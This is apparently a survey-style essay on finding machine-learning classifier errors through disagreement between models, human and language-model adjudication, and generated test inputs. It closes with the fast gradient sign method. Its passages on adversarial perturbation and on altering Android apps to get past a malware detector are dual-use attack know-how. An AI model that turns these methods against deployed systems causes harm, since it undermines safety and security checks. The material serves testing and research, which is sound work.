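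Wang and colleagues say that the method compares models and can't measure how accurate any of them is. It also assumes that the models are reasonably good, because the counterexamples that a poor model produces may not mean much. They admit that WordNet distance only partly matches how people think about similarity, and they recommend using the competition alongside ordinary accuracy tests. The method also misses errors that the models share. VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 ImageNet-A photographs, and a comparison of those two models would miss all of them.

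In a disagreement search with a fixed target and reference, the engineer runs only one of this design's 55 comparisons and can spend the whole labelling budget on it.

### Images on which both models fail

Yan and colleagues ran the same kind of competition with ten segmentation models from 2015 to 2019 and more than 100,000 images from the web. To measure how much two models agreed on an image, they divided the number of pixels that both models assigned to a class by the number that at least one did, then averaged over the classes. The result is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that never overlap. For each class and each ordered pair of models, they chose the image with the lowest agreement, which gave 833 images after they removed repeats. Seven people then outlined the objects by hand and checked each other's work.

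On the standard benchmark, PASCAL VOC, all ten models scored above 0.6 by this measure when compared with human outlines. On the selected images, nearly 85% of the scores were below 0.6. On most of these images, both of the models that had disagreed failed. The other eight models, which had played no part in choosing the image, did only slightly better.

Both models were wrong in fewer than one in seven of Wang and colleagues' images. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a segmentation, unlike a class label, can be partly right. Still, if both models usually fail, the search finds many errors but the reference model's answers are of little use as corrections. The engineer would have to pay people to draw the right outlines, and Yan and colleagues note that outlining an object can take ten times as long as drawing a box around it.

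In a second test, on 4,256 images of street scenes, two graduate students chose the better of two predictions, to save labour. Their choices are enough for a ranking, but don't show whether the better prediction was any good.

### Searching with only one model

A second model costs money to run, so it should find errors that the target's own output can't reveal. The obvious alternative, checking the inputs on which the target has the lowest confidence, finds many errors, but mostly ones that could be expected from the low confidence. If a classifier is right as often as its confidence implies, 30% of its answers at 0.7 confidence will be wrong, and the engineer learns nothing new by finding them.

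Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, therefore judge a search by the ratio

errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

The ratio is the number of errors found divided by the number expected if the confidence values are accurate. For 50 images at 0.9 confidence, the expected number is 5, so finding 10 errors gives a ratio of 2.

Their own search uses small-perturbation attacks, in which a program alters each image until the target classifier's label changes and records the size of the alteration. The researchers then fit a curve showing the typical size at each level of confidence. Images that needed a much smaller alteration than is typical for their confidence rank highest. If the target labelled the glove on the beach "starfish" with 0.93 confidence, but a tiny alteration changed the label, the photograph would rank high even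 though no second model had classified it.

The researchers tested this on a classifier for cats and dogs, after removing black cats from its training data. They searched only images that the classifier had labelled "cat" with more than 0.65 confidence. Over 1,000 repetitions, the adversarial-distance search found about four times the expected number of errors in its first 20 images and more than twice the expected number in its first 50. Random sampling, the low-confidence search and two methods based on clustering similar images all found close to the expected number. The low-confidence search found more errors in total, because it picked images on which errors were more likely anyway. The first errors from the adversarial-distance search included dogs with pale fur or against pale backgrounds, which pointed towards the planted bias.

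The advantage depends on the classifier. In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extended the method to data other than images and tested it on three deliberately biased classifiers. The ratio was close to 1 for the one that sorted sentences into objective and subjective, about 2 for the one that sorted speech sounds, and well above 1 for the one that sorted yeast proteins. Every search did well on the protein classifier because it was badly overconfident.

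Neither paper tested a search with a second model, but the MAD results allow a rough comparison. Each of the 1,650 images had two predictions, and about 1,331 of these 3,300 predictions were wrong. Every prediction had a confidence of at least 0.8, so at most 660 errors were expected. The ratio of actual to expected errors was therefore at least 2, which is in the same range as for adversarial distance. However, Bennette and colleagues had adjusted their classifiers' confidence values to make them more accurate, and Wang and colleagues report no such adjustment, so some of the MAD ratio may just reflect ordinary overconfidence.

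Gorbett and Jana tested this directly on pairs of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They measured how well various scores separate the target's wrong answers from its right ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over pairs whose accuracies differ by more than five percentage points. Scoring at random would give 0.5.

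| Score | MMLU (multiple choice) | Trivia with a passage to read | Trivia without a passage | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Perplexity under the second model | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Spread in meaning of ten answers from the target alone | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Checking whether the second model gives a different answer did best on three of the four tests, with the largest advantage on multiple-choice questions and mathematics. On trivia questions without a passage, asking the target the same question ten times worked slightly better, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact tends to guess differently each time.

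Using the second model can also be worse than chance. For one pair whose accuracies on the trivia questions differed by a single point, the perplexity score got 0.42, while the target's own uncertainty got 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to the two models having similar gaps in their knowledge or nearly the same accuracy. On MMLU, however, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of the same size but from different developers. Since the target's confidence is available anyway, an engineer who isn't sure how much better the reference is could rank some of the inputs by each method and compare how many errors each finds.

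If the pool already has labels, a second model is unnecessary, and one can keep every input on which the target's answer differs from the label. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) applies this method to a model that answers questions about images. The model's answer differed from the label on 22.2% of 2.5 million examples. One of the researchers checked 100 of these disagreements, 20 from each of five types of question. The model was wrong in only 45, the label was wrong in 37, and the other 18 were ambiguous.

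## How do people decide which model is wrong?

When two models give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. An engineer could skip checking which model is wrong by assuming that the reference model is always right, but every disagreement caused by the reference's mistakes would then count as a mistake by the target model.

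Suppose the target sorts 10,000 photographs into gloves and socks and gets 500 wrong. The reference gets 400 wrong, including 250 that the target also gets wrong. The models disagree on 400 photographs, so an engineer who trusts the reference would report 400 target errors. Only 250 of these are real, because the target was right about the other 150. The engineer would also miss the 250 shared errors, and so would report an error rate of 4% instead of 5%. Even a perfect target would appear to be wrong on 4% of the photographs, because the reference is wrong on that many.

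The false findings may also look like a systematic error. If 100 of the 150 photographs show mittens that the reference mistook for socks, the engineer might conclude that the target has trouble with mittens and retrain it to label them as socks.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Labellers shouldn't know which model gave which answer, and the order of the two answers should be random for each input. Otherwise, people who expect the larger model to be right may favour it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used both precautions when people compared two methods of describing what parts of a language model do.

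It may be better not to mention a model to the people who judge. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes CATS4ML, a competition in which ten people searched a large image collection for pictures that a machine had probably labelled wrongly. One group of raters then decided whether a label such as "bird" applied to each picture. A second group saw the machine's prediction and decided whether it was correct. The two groups reached different verdicts on 35.8% of the 8,326 pairs of picture and label that both rated. In nearly all of these cases, one group's verdict was "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs got a clear yes from one group and a clear no from the other. The groups were made up of different people, partly from different countries, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference. Still, a question about the picture is simpler, and it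 gives raters no reason to side with or against a machine.

Labellers also need to be able to answer "both" or "neither", which were the right verdicts for nearly half the images in the MAD competition. Adding a "cannot tell" option keeps guesses out of the results. In the first round of CATS4ML ratings, "unable to tell" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs. Some labels can't be checked from the image alone, such as whether a person in a white coat is a physician or whether a roast turkey is a Thanksgiving dinner.

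Several labellers are better than one, provided they make different mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three labellers and 94% with five. Voting doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, which an odd camera angle can cause.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used most of these options to check the labels of ten well-known test sets. A program flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful given a classifier's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. They compared the example with typical pictures of each class and chose the existing label, the label the classifier predicted, both or neither. The researchers counted the existing label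 as an error if fewer than three workers supported it, which happened with 51% of the flagged examples on average. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across the ten test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the program didn't flag.

The ImageNet figure depends heavily on how one counts unclear cases. Of the 2,916 errors, a majority chose the classifier's label for 1,428 and neither label for 293. For another 597, the majority saw both labels in the picture, and for 598 there was no majority. Leaving out the last two groups would reduce the count to 1,721, or 3.4% of the validation set.

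An engineer needs to choose a rule for ties before looking at the results. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty image data, resolves ties in favour of the existing label in a check on its expert labels. In a disagreement search, it seems safer to report undecided cases separately. If people examine 200 disagreements and find the target wrong in 140, not wrong in 30 and can't settle the other 30, the target is wrong in between 70% and 85% of them.

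The choice of workers can matter more than the rule. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the check on film and product reviews after noticing that some workers spent implausibly little time on each text. They kept the rule of three out of five but required workers to meet four additional conditions. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on the film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on the product reviews. The verdict changed for 434 of the 1,000 product reviews, and the number judged mislabeled fell from 732 to 510.

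### Yes-or-no questions and free labelling

The yes-or-no questions that Wang and colleagues used are quick to answer, but people may accept a suggestion they would never have made themselves.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, took every ImageNet validation image that the network ResNet-101 had got wrong according to the official label. They showed each image to five workers, asked whether the network's answer was relevant to it, and counted the answer as correct if at least four said yes. Under this rule, 58% of the network's apparent mistakes counted as correct, and its top-1 error, the share of images for which its first choice is wrong, fell from 22.69% to 9.47%.

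The true error rate is probably higher than the corrected one. "Relevant" is a loose standard, since someone could accept "wing" for a picture of an airliner. Stock and Cisse also didn't recheck the images on which the network and the label agreed, so their correction could only lower the error rate. Wang and colleagues asked about both models' answers, which at least treats the two models equally.

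In free labelling, people describe the input without seeing either model's answer, and someone later compares their labels with the models' answers. This takes longer, but it avoids leading the labeller and provides the right label even when both models are wrong, which an engineer needs for retraining. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with errors in medical text, uses an intermediate method in which adjudicators look for factual errors in a passage themselves before reading earlier reviewers' comments on the errors they had found.

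People have relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set in both ways, so the two can be compared directly. Raters for the ReaL labels accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, while raters for ReImageNet started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, finds that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but high agreement is expected when most labels are right. In a random sample of 292 images, only 36% of the labels that were wrong according to ReaL were also wrong according to ReImageNet. Among images that eight classifiers had all got wrong, the figure was 69%.

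Neither method is clearly the right one. For most searches, it would be reasonable to ask yes-or-no questions about every selected input and use free labelling only where both answers are no. Labelling a small sample both ways would show how much the choice of method affects the yield.

### Why disagreements contain so many doubtful cases

Two good models agree on most clear inputs, so a search for disagreements discards those inputs. The models are much more likely to disagree on an ambiguous input. Suppose 2% of a pool of 100,000 inputs are ambiguous, and the models disagree on half of those but on only 1% of the clear ones. The search returns 1,000 ambiguous inputs and 980 clear ones, so ambiguous inputs make up 51% of the disagreements. If better models disagree on only 0.5% of the clear inputs, that share rises to 67%.

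When an engineer compares a model's answers with existing labels, the labels are also wrong more often where the two disagree. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (2026), experts reviewed 1,789 images of white blood cells for which a model's answer differed from the label. The label was wrong in 54.5%, the model was wrong in 34.9%, and the remaining 10.6% were ambiguous. The experts also reviewed 1,954 images on which the model and the label agreed, and found 8.0% mislabelled, about a seventh of the rate among the disagreements.

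That second review was worth doing because a wrong label can also hide a model's mistake. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels in a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is in a picture. After the correction, the number of times a model wrongly reported seeing an object almost doubled for most models on one of the benchmark's three subsets.

Guo measured how the proportion of wrong labels changes when more classifiers must get an image wrong for it to be selected. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% have a wrong label. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything actually there, which is what someone collecting hard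 images would want. Guo had language-model agents run the experiments and has yet to release the code, so others still need to check these numbers.

Cases can remain doubtful even after many people have rated them. In CATS4ML, Parrish and colleagues combined all the ratings and called a pair clear if at least 66% of raters gave the same yes or no answer. Of the 10,668 pairs, 38.5% didn't meet this standard, including just over half of the "bird" pairs. For one picture, 92% of the American raters chose "bird" while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. The contestants had deliberately looked for difficult pictures, and without a random sample for comparison, the study can't show how much their searching increased the ambiguity.

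*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measures how much people agree about text examples that are hard for language models. Each example had labels from five people. The researchers removed the easy examples with an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of the text, discards the examples that these classifiers usually get right, and repeats the process. They ran it with 18 different language models. The labellers had agreed less about the remaining examples than about the full set, and agreement fell further when the researchers filtered with a stronger model. They couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

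Human checking can remove the excess. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that classifiers got wrong and that people selected as clear pictures of single objects. Guo had one person relabel 200 of them. The person could decide on 140, and 10% of those had wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet itself. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled a model, excludes questions that annotators considered invalid. It has fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set of picture questions (10.5% against 19.2%).

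However, throwing out every contested case may go too far. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, trained a model only on examples that people had written to fool an earlier model and that other people had then agreed on. It was about as accurate as a model trained on ordinary examples, but much more overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. The overconfidence disappeared when the training data included both kinds of example. The two datasets differed in other ways, so the agreement filter may not be the cause of the overconfidence. It still makes sense to keep the contested inputs with all their votes and leave them out of the target model's error count.

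### Can a language model do the adjudication?

Paying five people to examine every disagreement is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges instead. On some tasks, these models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language model and human annotators decided whether chatbot responses broke a rule. The model agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two people rated responses on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one person in 80% of cases and the other in 62%, while the two people gave the same score in 56%.

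Similar levels of agreement can hide a serious weakness, though. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between a language model and a person on the study's hardest question, which had four possible answers, and 0.54 between two people. But on the responses where both people chose the same answer, the language model chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four answers into two raised this to 85.2%. An engineer should therefore check a language model separately on the cases that people find clear.

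In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and a language model's success in matching the most common label depended strongly on how much the five people agreed. Since a disagreement search collects contested inputs, a language model that does well on a random sample will probably do worse on the search results.

Adding more language models doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models scored legal reasoning for comprehensiveness and agreed with each other much more than three people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a scale similar to kappa). Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. That average was a shaky standard because the people agreed so little, but the language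 models' agreement wasn't evidence that they were right.

The judge may make the same mistakes as the reference. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, so a judge related to the reference could confirm the false findings that adjudication is supposed to catch. A judge may also favour its own writing or the answer it reads first. Swapping the order of the two answers and asking again can show whether order affected the judgement, but it won't reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the reference.

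Language models can be too cautious as well. According to *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), most disagreements between models and people about court opinions arose because the model answered "hard to say" where a person had taken a side. This does little harm if the engineer sends the undecided cases to people, but missing errors does more harm. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images that were hard for classifiers, 86% of the labels that both models rejected were wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, both models rejected only one of the 14 labels that the human annotator had identified as wrong.

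Since results vary so much, it makes sense to test the language model on the task at hand. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when each item has labels from at least three people. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the language model's label, and measures how much the agreement changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. The language model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% significance level, a rise in disagreement of more than a tenth.

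Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The task mattered most. Every model passed on one dataset, and none did on several others. The researchers also had reliable correct answers for one set of images. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on that set, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

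About 100 items are often enough for the test, but Omar and colleagues advise against using it where human agreement is below 0.2, because the result then means little. The test also can't detect a bias that the people and the language model share. If a search returns 1,000 disagreements, an engineer could have three people label a random 100 and run the test on those. If the language model passes, it can judge the other 900, and people can judge the cases it leaves undecided.

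## What changes when the inputs are generated?

Two accurate models may disagree on very few real inputs. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) compares two classifiers of handwritten digits that are 99.3% and 99.5% accurate and disagree on only 82 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. An engineer who wants more disagreements can collect more real inputs or generate new ones with an optimiser. The optimiser changes an input in small steps that push the two models' outputs apart, and stops when their answers differ. For this pair of classifiers, one hour of such a search produced about 5,000 disagreements.

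People still have to judge the results, and they have more to decide when the inputs are generated, because the reference model's higher accuracy is then only weak evidence of which answer is right.

### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied to neural networks the kind of testing that McKeeman had described for compilers. Their program takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed, which is an unlabelled input that all of them put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the seed to make j's answer differ from the others'. To do this, it maximises

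Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

where the sum runs over every network k except j. F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test input has activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

Suppose there are three networks, λ₁ is 1, and we ignore the neuron for now. If every network gives the seed's class a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. A slightly darker copy might get 0.85 and 0.80 from the other two networks but only 0.10 from j, so the total rises to 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.10 = 1.55. The program uses the networks' weights to calculate how each pixel affects the total, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats until j outputs a different class.

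The last term increases neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output has passed a threshold on at least one test input. Pei and colleagues added it because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault. In three runs on handwritten digits, the term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, but the images ended up 7% to 30% further from their seeds. Pei and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of variety, but it's a weak measure because images can lie far from their seeds and all fail for the same reason.

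Constraints keep the inputs realistic. One lets the program only brighten or darken every pixel equally. In one example, a self-driving network steers left on a photograph of a bend but right, into the guardrail, on a darker copy. Another constraint confines the changes to a single rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens, and another adds small black patches to imitate dirt. With Android apps, the program may add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components, but can't delete entries or change the code.

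Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks. From 2,000 seeds, the program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, averaging about one a second on a laptop. Disagreements take longer to find when the networks are similar. When the training sets of two small digit-recognition networks differed by 10,000 images, the first disagreement took 257 steps on average. When they differed by 100 images, it took 616, and when they differed by a single image, the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

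Pei and colleagues use majority agreement in place of human labels. If two networks output "7" and one outputs "9", they count the "9" as the mistake, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. That assumption is reasonable for an input found in a pool. The vote is much weaker evidence for a generated input, because the program chose in advance which network would disagree and favored changes that kept the others on the original class. If it had chosen a different network as j, it could have produced a majority against that one.

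The constraint on how the input can change is the better reason to treat the original class as correct. A picture of a car still shows a car after slight darkening, and malware is still malware if its code hasn't changed. If the seed's class was right and the change preserves it, network j is wrong whatever the other networks output. But if the picture has become too dark to make out, the other networks' agreement doesn't prove that the original class is still correct.

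### Searching without the weights

DeepXplore needs the networks' weights, which an engineer testing another company's model usually can't get, but DiffGAN needs only the models' outputs. It uses a generator, a network trained on real images to turn a list of numbers (here, 100) into a new image. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of 100 such lists, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps those that do best on two scores. One score is the distance between the two models' output probabilities, plus 1 if they choose different classes. The other is higher for images unlike those already found.

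Both scores are necessary. For one pair of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a search using only the first score found 109,146 disagreements, while the full method found 80,700. But the larger collection scored less than a third as high on one of the paper's measures of variety.

DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, an earlier program that alters existing images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues then had three people judge whether sampled images from several pairs of models were recognisable. The reviewers accepted 80% to 91% of the digit images and 71% to 78% of the CIFAR-10 images as valid. They didn't judge which model was right, so these figures don't show how often a disagreement exposed a given model's error.

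### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, wanted to know which networks classify images as people do. A controversial stimulus is an input to which two models give confident, conflicting answers. For models A and B and classes a and b, the paper scores an image by

min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains an a. The score is high only if A detects a but not b, while B detects b but not a. If the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.7, just under the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. Their program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score.

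At least one model must be wrong about such an image. Suppose A detects only a 7 and B detects only a 3. If the image shows just one of these digits, the model that detected the other is wrong. If it shows neither, both models are wrong. They are also both wrong if it shows both digits, because each gave a low probability to a digit that is there. The score therefore avoids the problem of photographs with two objects, which made up much of the MAD competition's results. Ordinary classifiers that output one class per image don't avoid this problem.

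Golan and colleagues regard an adversarial example as a special case in which a model disagrees with the truth rather than with another model. A small-perturbation attack has to assume that the change leaves the image's true class the same. An optimiser that makes two models disagree can change the image by any amount. People need to judge only the final image, and their judgment may disagree with one model or both.

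In the first experiment, 30 people looked at 720 generated images and 100 ordinary test images of handwritten digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. The researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. Most were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. Others were generative, meaning they had learned what images of each digit look like. When the program set two discriminative models against each other, it often produced images in which people could see no digit at all, so both models were wrong. When it set a discriminative model against a generative one, it almost always produced a legible digit, which was the one the generative model had detected.

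Two generative models matched people's ratings best across all 820 images, but they did worse than the discriminative models on the 100 ordinary images. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the model that best matched people on ordinary photographs came only fourth when generated images were included. An engineer who chose a reference model by its performance on ordinary images could easily have chosen one that did worse on the generated images.

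Golan and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture, and be very accurate on such photographs. An optimiser that can alter those traces could change the network's answer without changing the animal.

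### Four classifiers and sixty people

The digit experiment used small models, and many of its images were meaningless to people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four large ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using a generator to keep the images closer to real photographs. All four classifiers had undergone adversarial training, in which a program alters each training image to cause an error and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The program changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

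For each pair of classifiers f and g, the researchers gave f a target class A and g a different target class B. They then looked for an image x that minimised

L = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f assigns to class A. L is close to zero only if both probabilities are close to 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.33. With 0.99 and 0.05, it is 3.0, so a high probability from one classifier can't make up for a low one from the other.

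The optimiser adjusted 130 numbers that controlled the input to BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, rather than adjusting pixels directly. Of these, 128 were the generator's usual random input, and the other two set the blend of the two classes. The optimiser ran for up to 500 rounds. In each round, it tried 22 candidates and shifted its search towards those with the lowest loss. It needed only the classifiers' probabilities, not their weights.

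The experiment used eight classes: four animals (such as lion and tailed frog) and four vehicles (such as garbage truck and race car). Two different classes can be assigned to two classifiers in 56 ways. For each of the six pairs of classifiers, the researchers kept three images per assignment, 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged 168 images each, which gave ten judgments per image. They chose between the two target classes and indicated how sure they were, without knowing that these classes were the predictions of two models.

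The table compares each classifier's accuracy on ordinary images with how often it matched people's choices on images generated to make it disagree with another classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 49.3% |

People agreed with each other far more often. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

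The four classifiers in the table had to average about 50%, however accurate they were. The two classifiers in a pair always favoured opposite answers, so each person's answer matched exactly one of them, and each classifier took part in half of the images. The average is therefore not evidence that the classifiers do no better than guessing.

The classifiers' scores could still differ widely from each other, however. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with about as much inconsistency as real people show. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, all four scores were within three percentage points of each other, and the least accurate classifier scored highest.

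The more accurate classifier would have had a much larger advantage on a random sample of ordinary images. Given error rates of 29.0% for ResNet-101 and 20.3% for Swin-L, Swin-L would be right in at least 59% of the cases where exactly one of them was right, and in 76% if the dominance probability were 0.04. On the generated images, the share of answers that matched one classifier in a pair ranged from 42.1% to 57.9%, and none of the six pairs differed significantly from an even split. Each score in the table has a 95% confidence interval of about four points either way, so the more accurate classifiers may still have had a small advantage that the experiment did not detect.

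The difficulty of the images doesn't explain the result, because the classifiers' agreement with people was still between 45.3% and 54.5% on images where all ten people gave the same answer. On images where people said they were certain, it was between 48.0% and 52.6%.

The forced choice limits what the experiment shows, because people had to pick one of two classes even if they saw neither. All the images contained something like an object, but Reznik and colleagues describe some as ambiguous or hard to describe. Ten people might all choose "lion" over "garbage truck" for a brown, furry shape that none would have called a lion unprompted. In that case, the classifier that matched them would be wrong too. The study therefore can't show how often both classifiers were wrong.

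The classifiers did better on images made to separate two of the others, matching people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 adversarially trained classifiers that hadn't been used to make the images. On average, these matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Because the way the images were made didn't fix this average in advance, the 14-point gap is better evidence that adversarially trained classifiers in general differ from people. Among the 17, accuracy on ordinary images had no significant correlation with agreement with people. But the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because there were so few models and their accuracies all lay between about 70% and 80%.

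An engineer who generates inputs could therefore keep a third model out of the optimisation. Going by these figures, its answer would be a better guide than the reference model's, but a worse one than a single person's.

### Why the reference loses its advantage

Maxwell's figure of 10 in 11 depends on how common each model's mistakes are among ordinary inputs. An optimiser searches for inputs instead of drawing them at random, so it can find a kind of image that a camera might produce once in a million photographs, if a few hundred small steps lead there. The mix of errors it finds then depends on how easily it can reach each model's mistakes, which accuracy doesn't measure.

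The loss function that Reznik and colleagues used is also symmetric between the two models. An image on which the reference is confidently wrong and the target confidently right lowers the loss just as much as the reverse. If the optimiser can find both kinds of image about equally easily, roughly half of the disagreements will be the reference's mistakes, even if the reference makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the target in normal use.

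The DeepXplore results also suggest that higher accuracy does little to protect a network against generated inputs. On the ImageNet, driving and PDF-malware tasks, the most accurate of the three networks had the most disagreements counted against it. For ImageNet, it had 1,996 out of 2,000 seeds, compared with 1,969 and 1,976 for the other two. But the most accurate digit network had the fewest disagreements, and all three Android networks reached 2,000. Most of the differences in accuracy were tiny.

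If Maxwell's attacker used every disagreement without checking, he would fail about half the time instead of one time in eleven, but he could try again. An engineer who used the reference's answers as training labels would be much worse off, because about half the labels would be wrong.

One way to avoid the problem is to establish the right answer before the optimiser starts. The engineer can take an input that people have already labelled, allow only changes that preserve its class, and have the optimiser push only the target towards a different answer. If the optimiser succeeds, the target is wrong. The reference is no longer needed to decide which model is right, but if its answer changes too, the alteration may have gone too far.

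### Would anyone meet these inputs?

How much an error on a generated input matters depends partly on whether that input could occur in use. A darker photograph of a road could, although changing every pixel by the same amount only roughly imitates dusk, which also brings headlights and long shadows. An attacker can use an altered Android app if it runs and gets past the malware detector, even if it doesn't resemble any existing app.

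The images that Golan and colleagues generated from noise are at the other extreme, since no customer would upload them. They chose such images because models trained on the same ordinary photographs mostly agree about such photographs, even when they rely on different features. Strange images reveal those differences better, so they are useful for studying how closely a model resembles human vision, but they are less useful to a company deciding which mistakes to fix first.

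The BigGAN images fall in between. They contain object-like shapes, but many come from blending two classes, such as a lion and a garbage truck, and few users will photograph anything like that. Reznik and colleagues point out that the errors don't contradict the classifiers' robustness in the technical sense, because adversarial training covers only small changes to real images.

The number of generated disagreements also doesn't measure how often errors occur in use, because it depends on how long the engineer runs the program. For the pair of digit classifiers with 82 disagreements in the test set, DiffGAN found about 5,000 in one hour and about 10,500 in three.

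Generated inputs can still lead an engineer to faults in real data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the nines in a set of handwritten digits as ones, then trained one network on the corrupted set and another on the original. They generated images that the original network classified as 9 and the corrupted one as 1, and searched for the training images most like them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The company with the beach photographs could do something similar. If an optimiser produced an image of a wet glove that the target classified as a starfish, the engineer could search the pool for similar real photographs and have people label them.

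## How does this differ from a small-perturbation attack?

A small-perturbation attack also generates inputs, but it starts from an image whose correct label is known and changes the image too little to change that label, so the attacker doesn't need a reference model or people to judge the result. The attack also finds different errors than a disagreement search does, and fixing one set often does little to fix the other.

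### One step along the gradient

Let x be an image that the target classifies correctly, y its class, and L(x, y) the loss, a number that rises as the target gives y a lower probability. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is the most that any pixel may change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a quick approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method:

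δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker brightens each pixel by ε if its entry is positive and darkens it by ε if its entry is negative.

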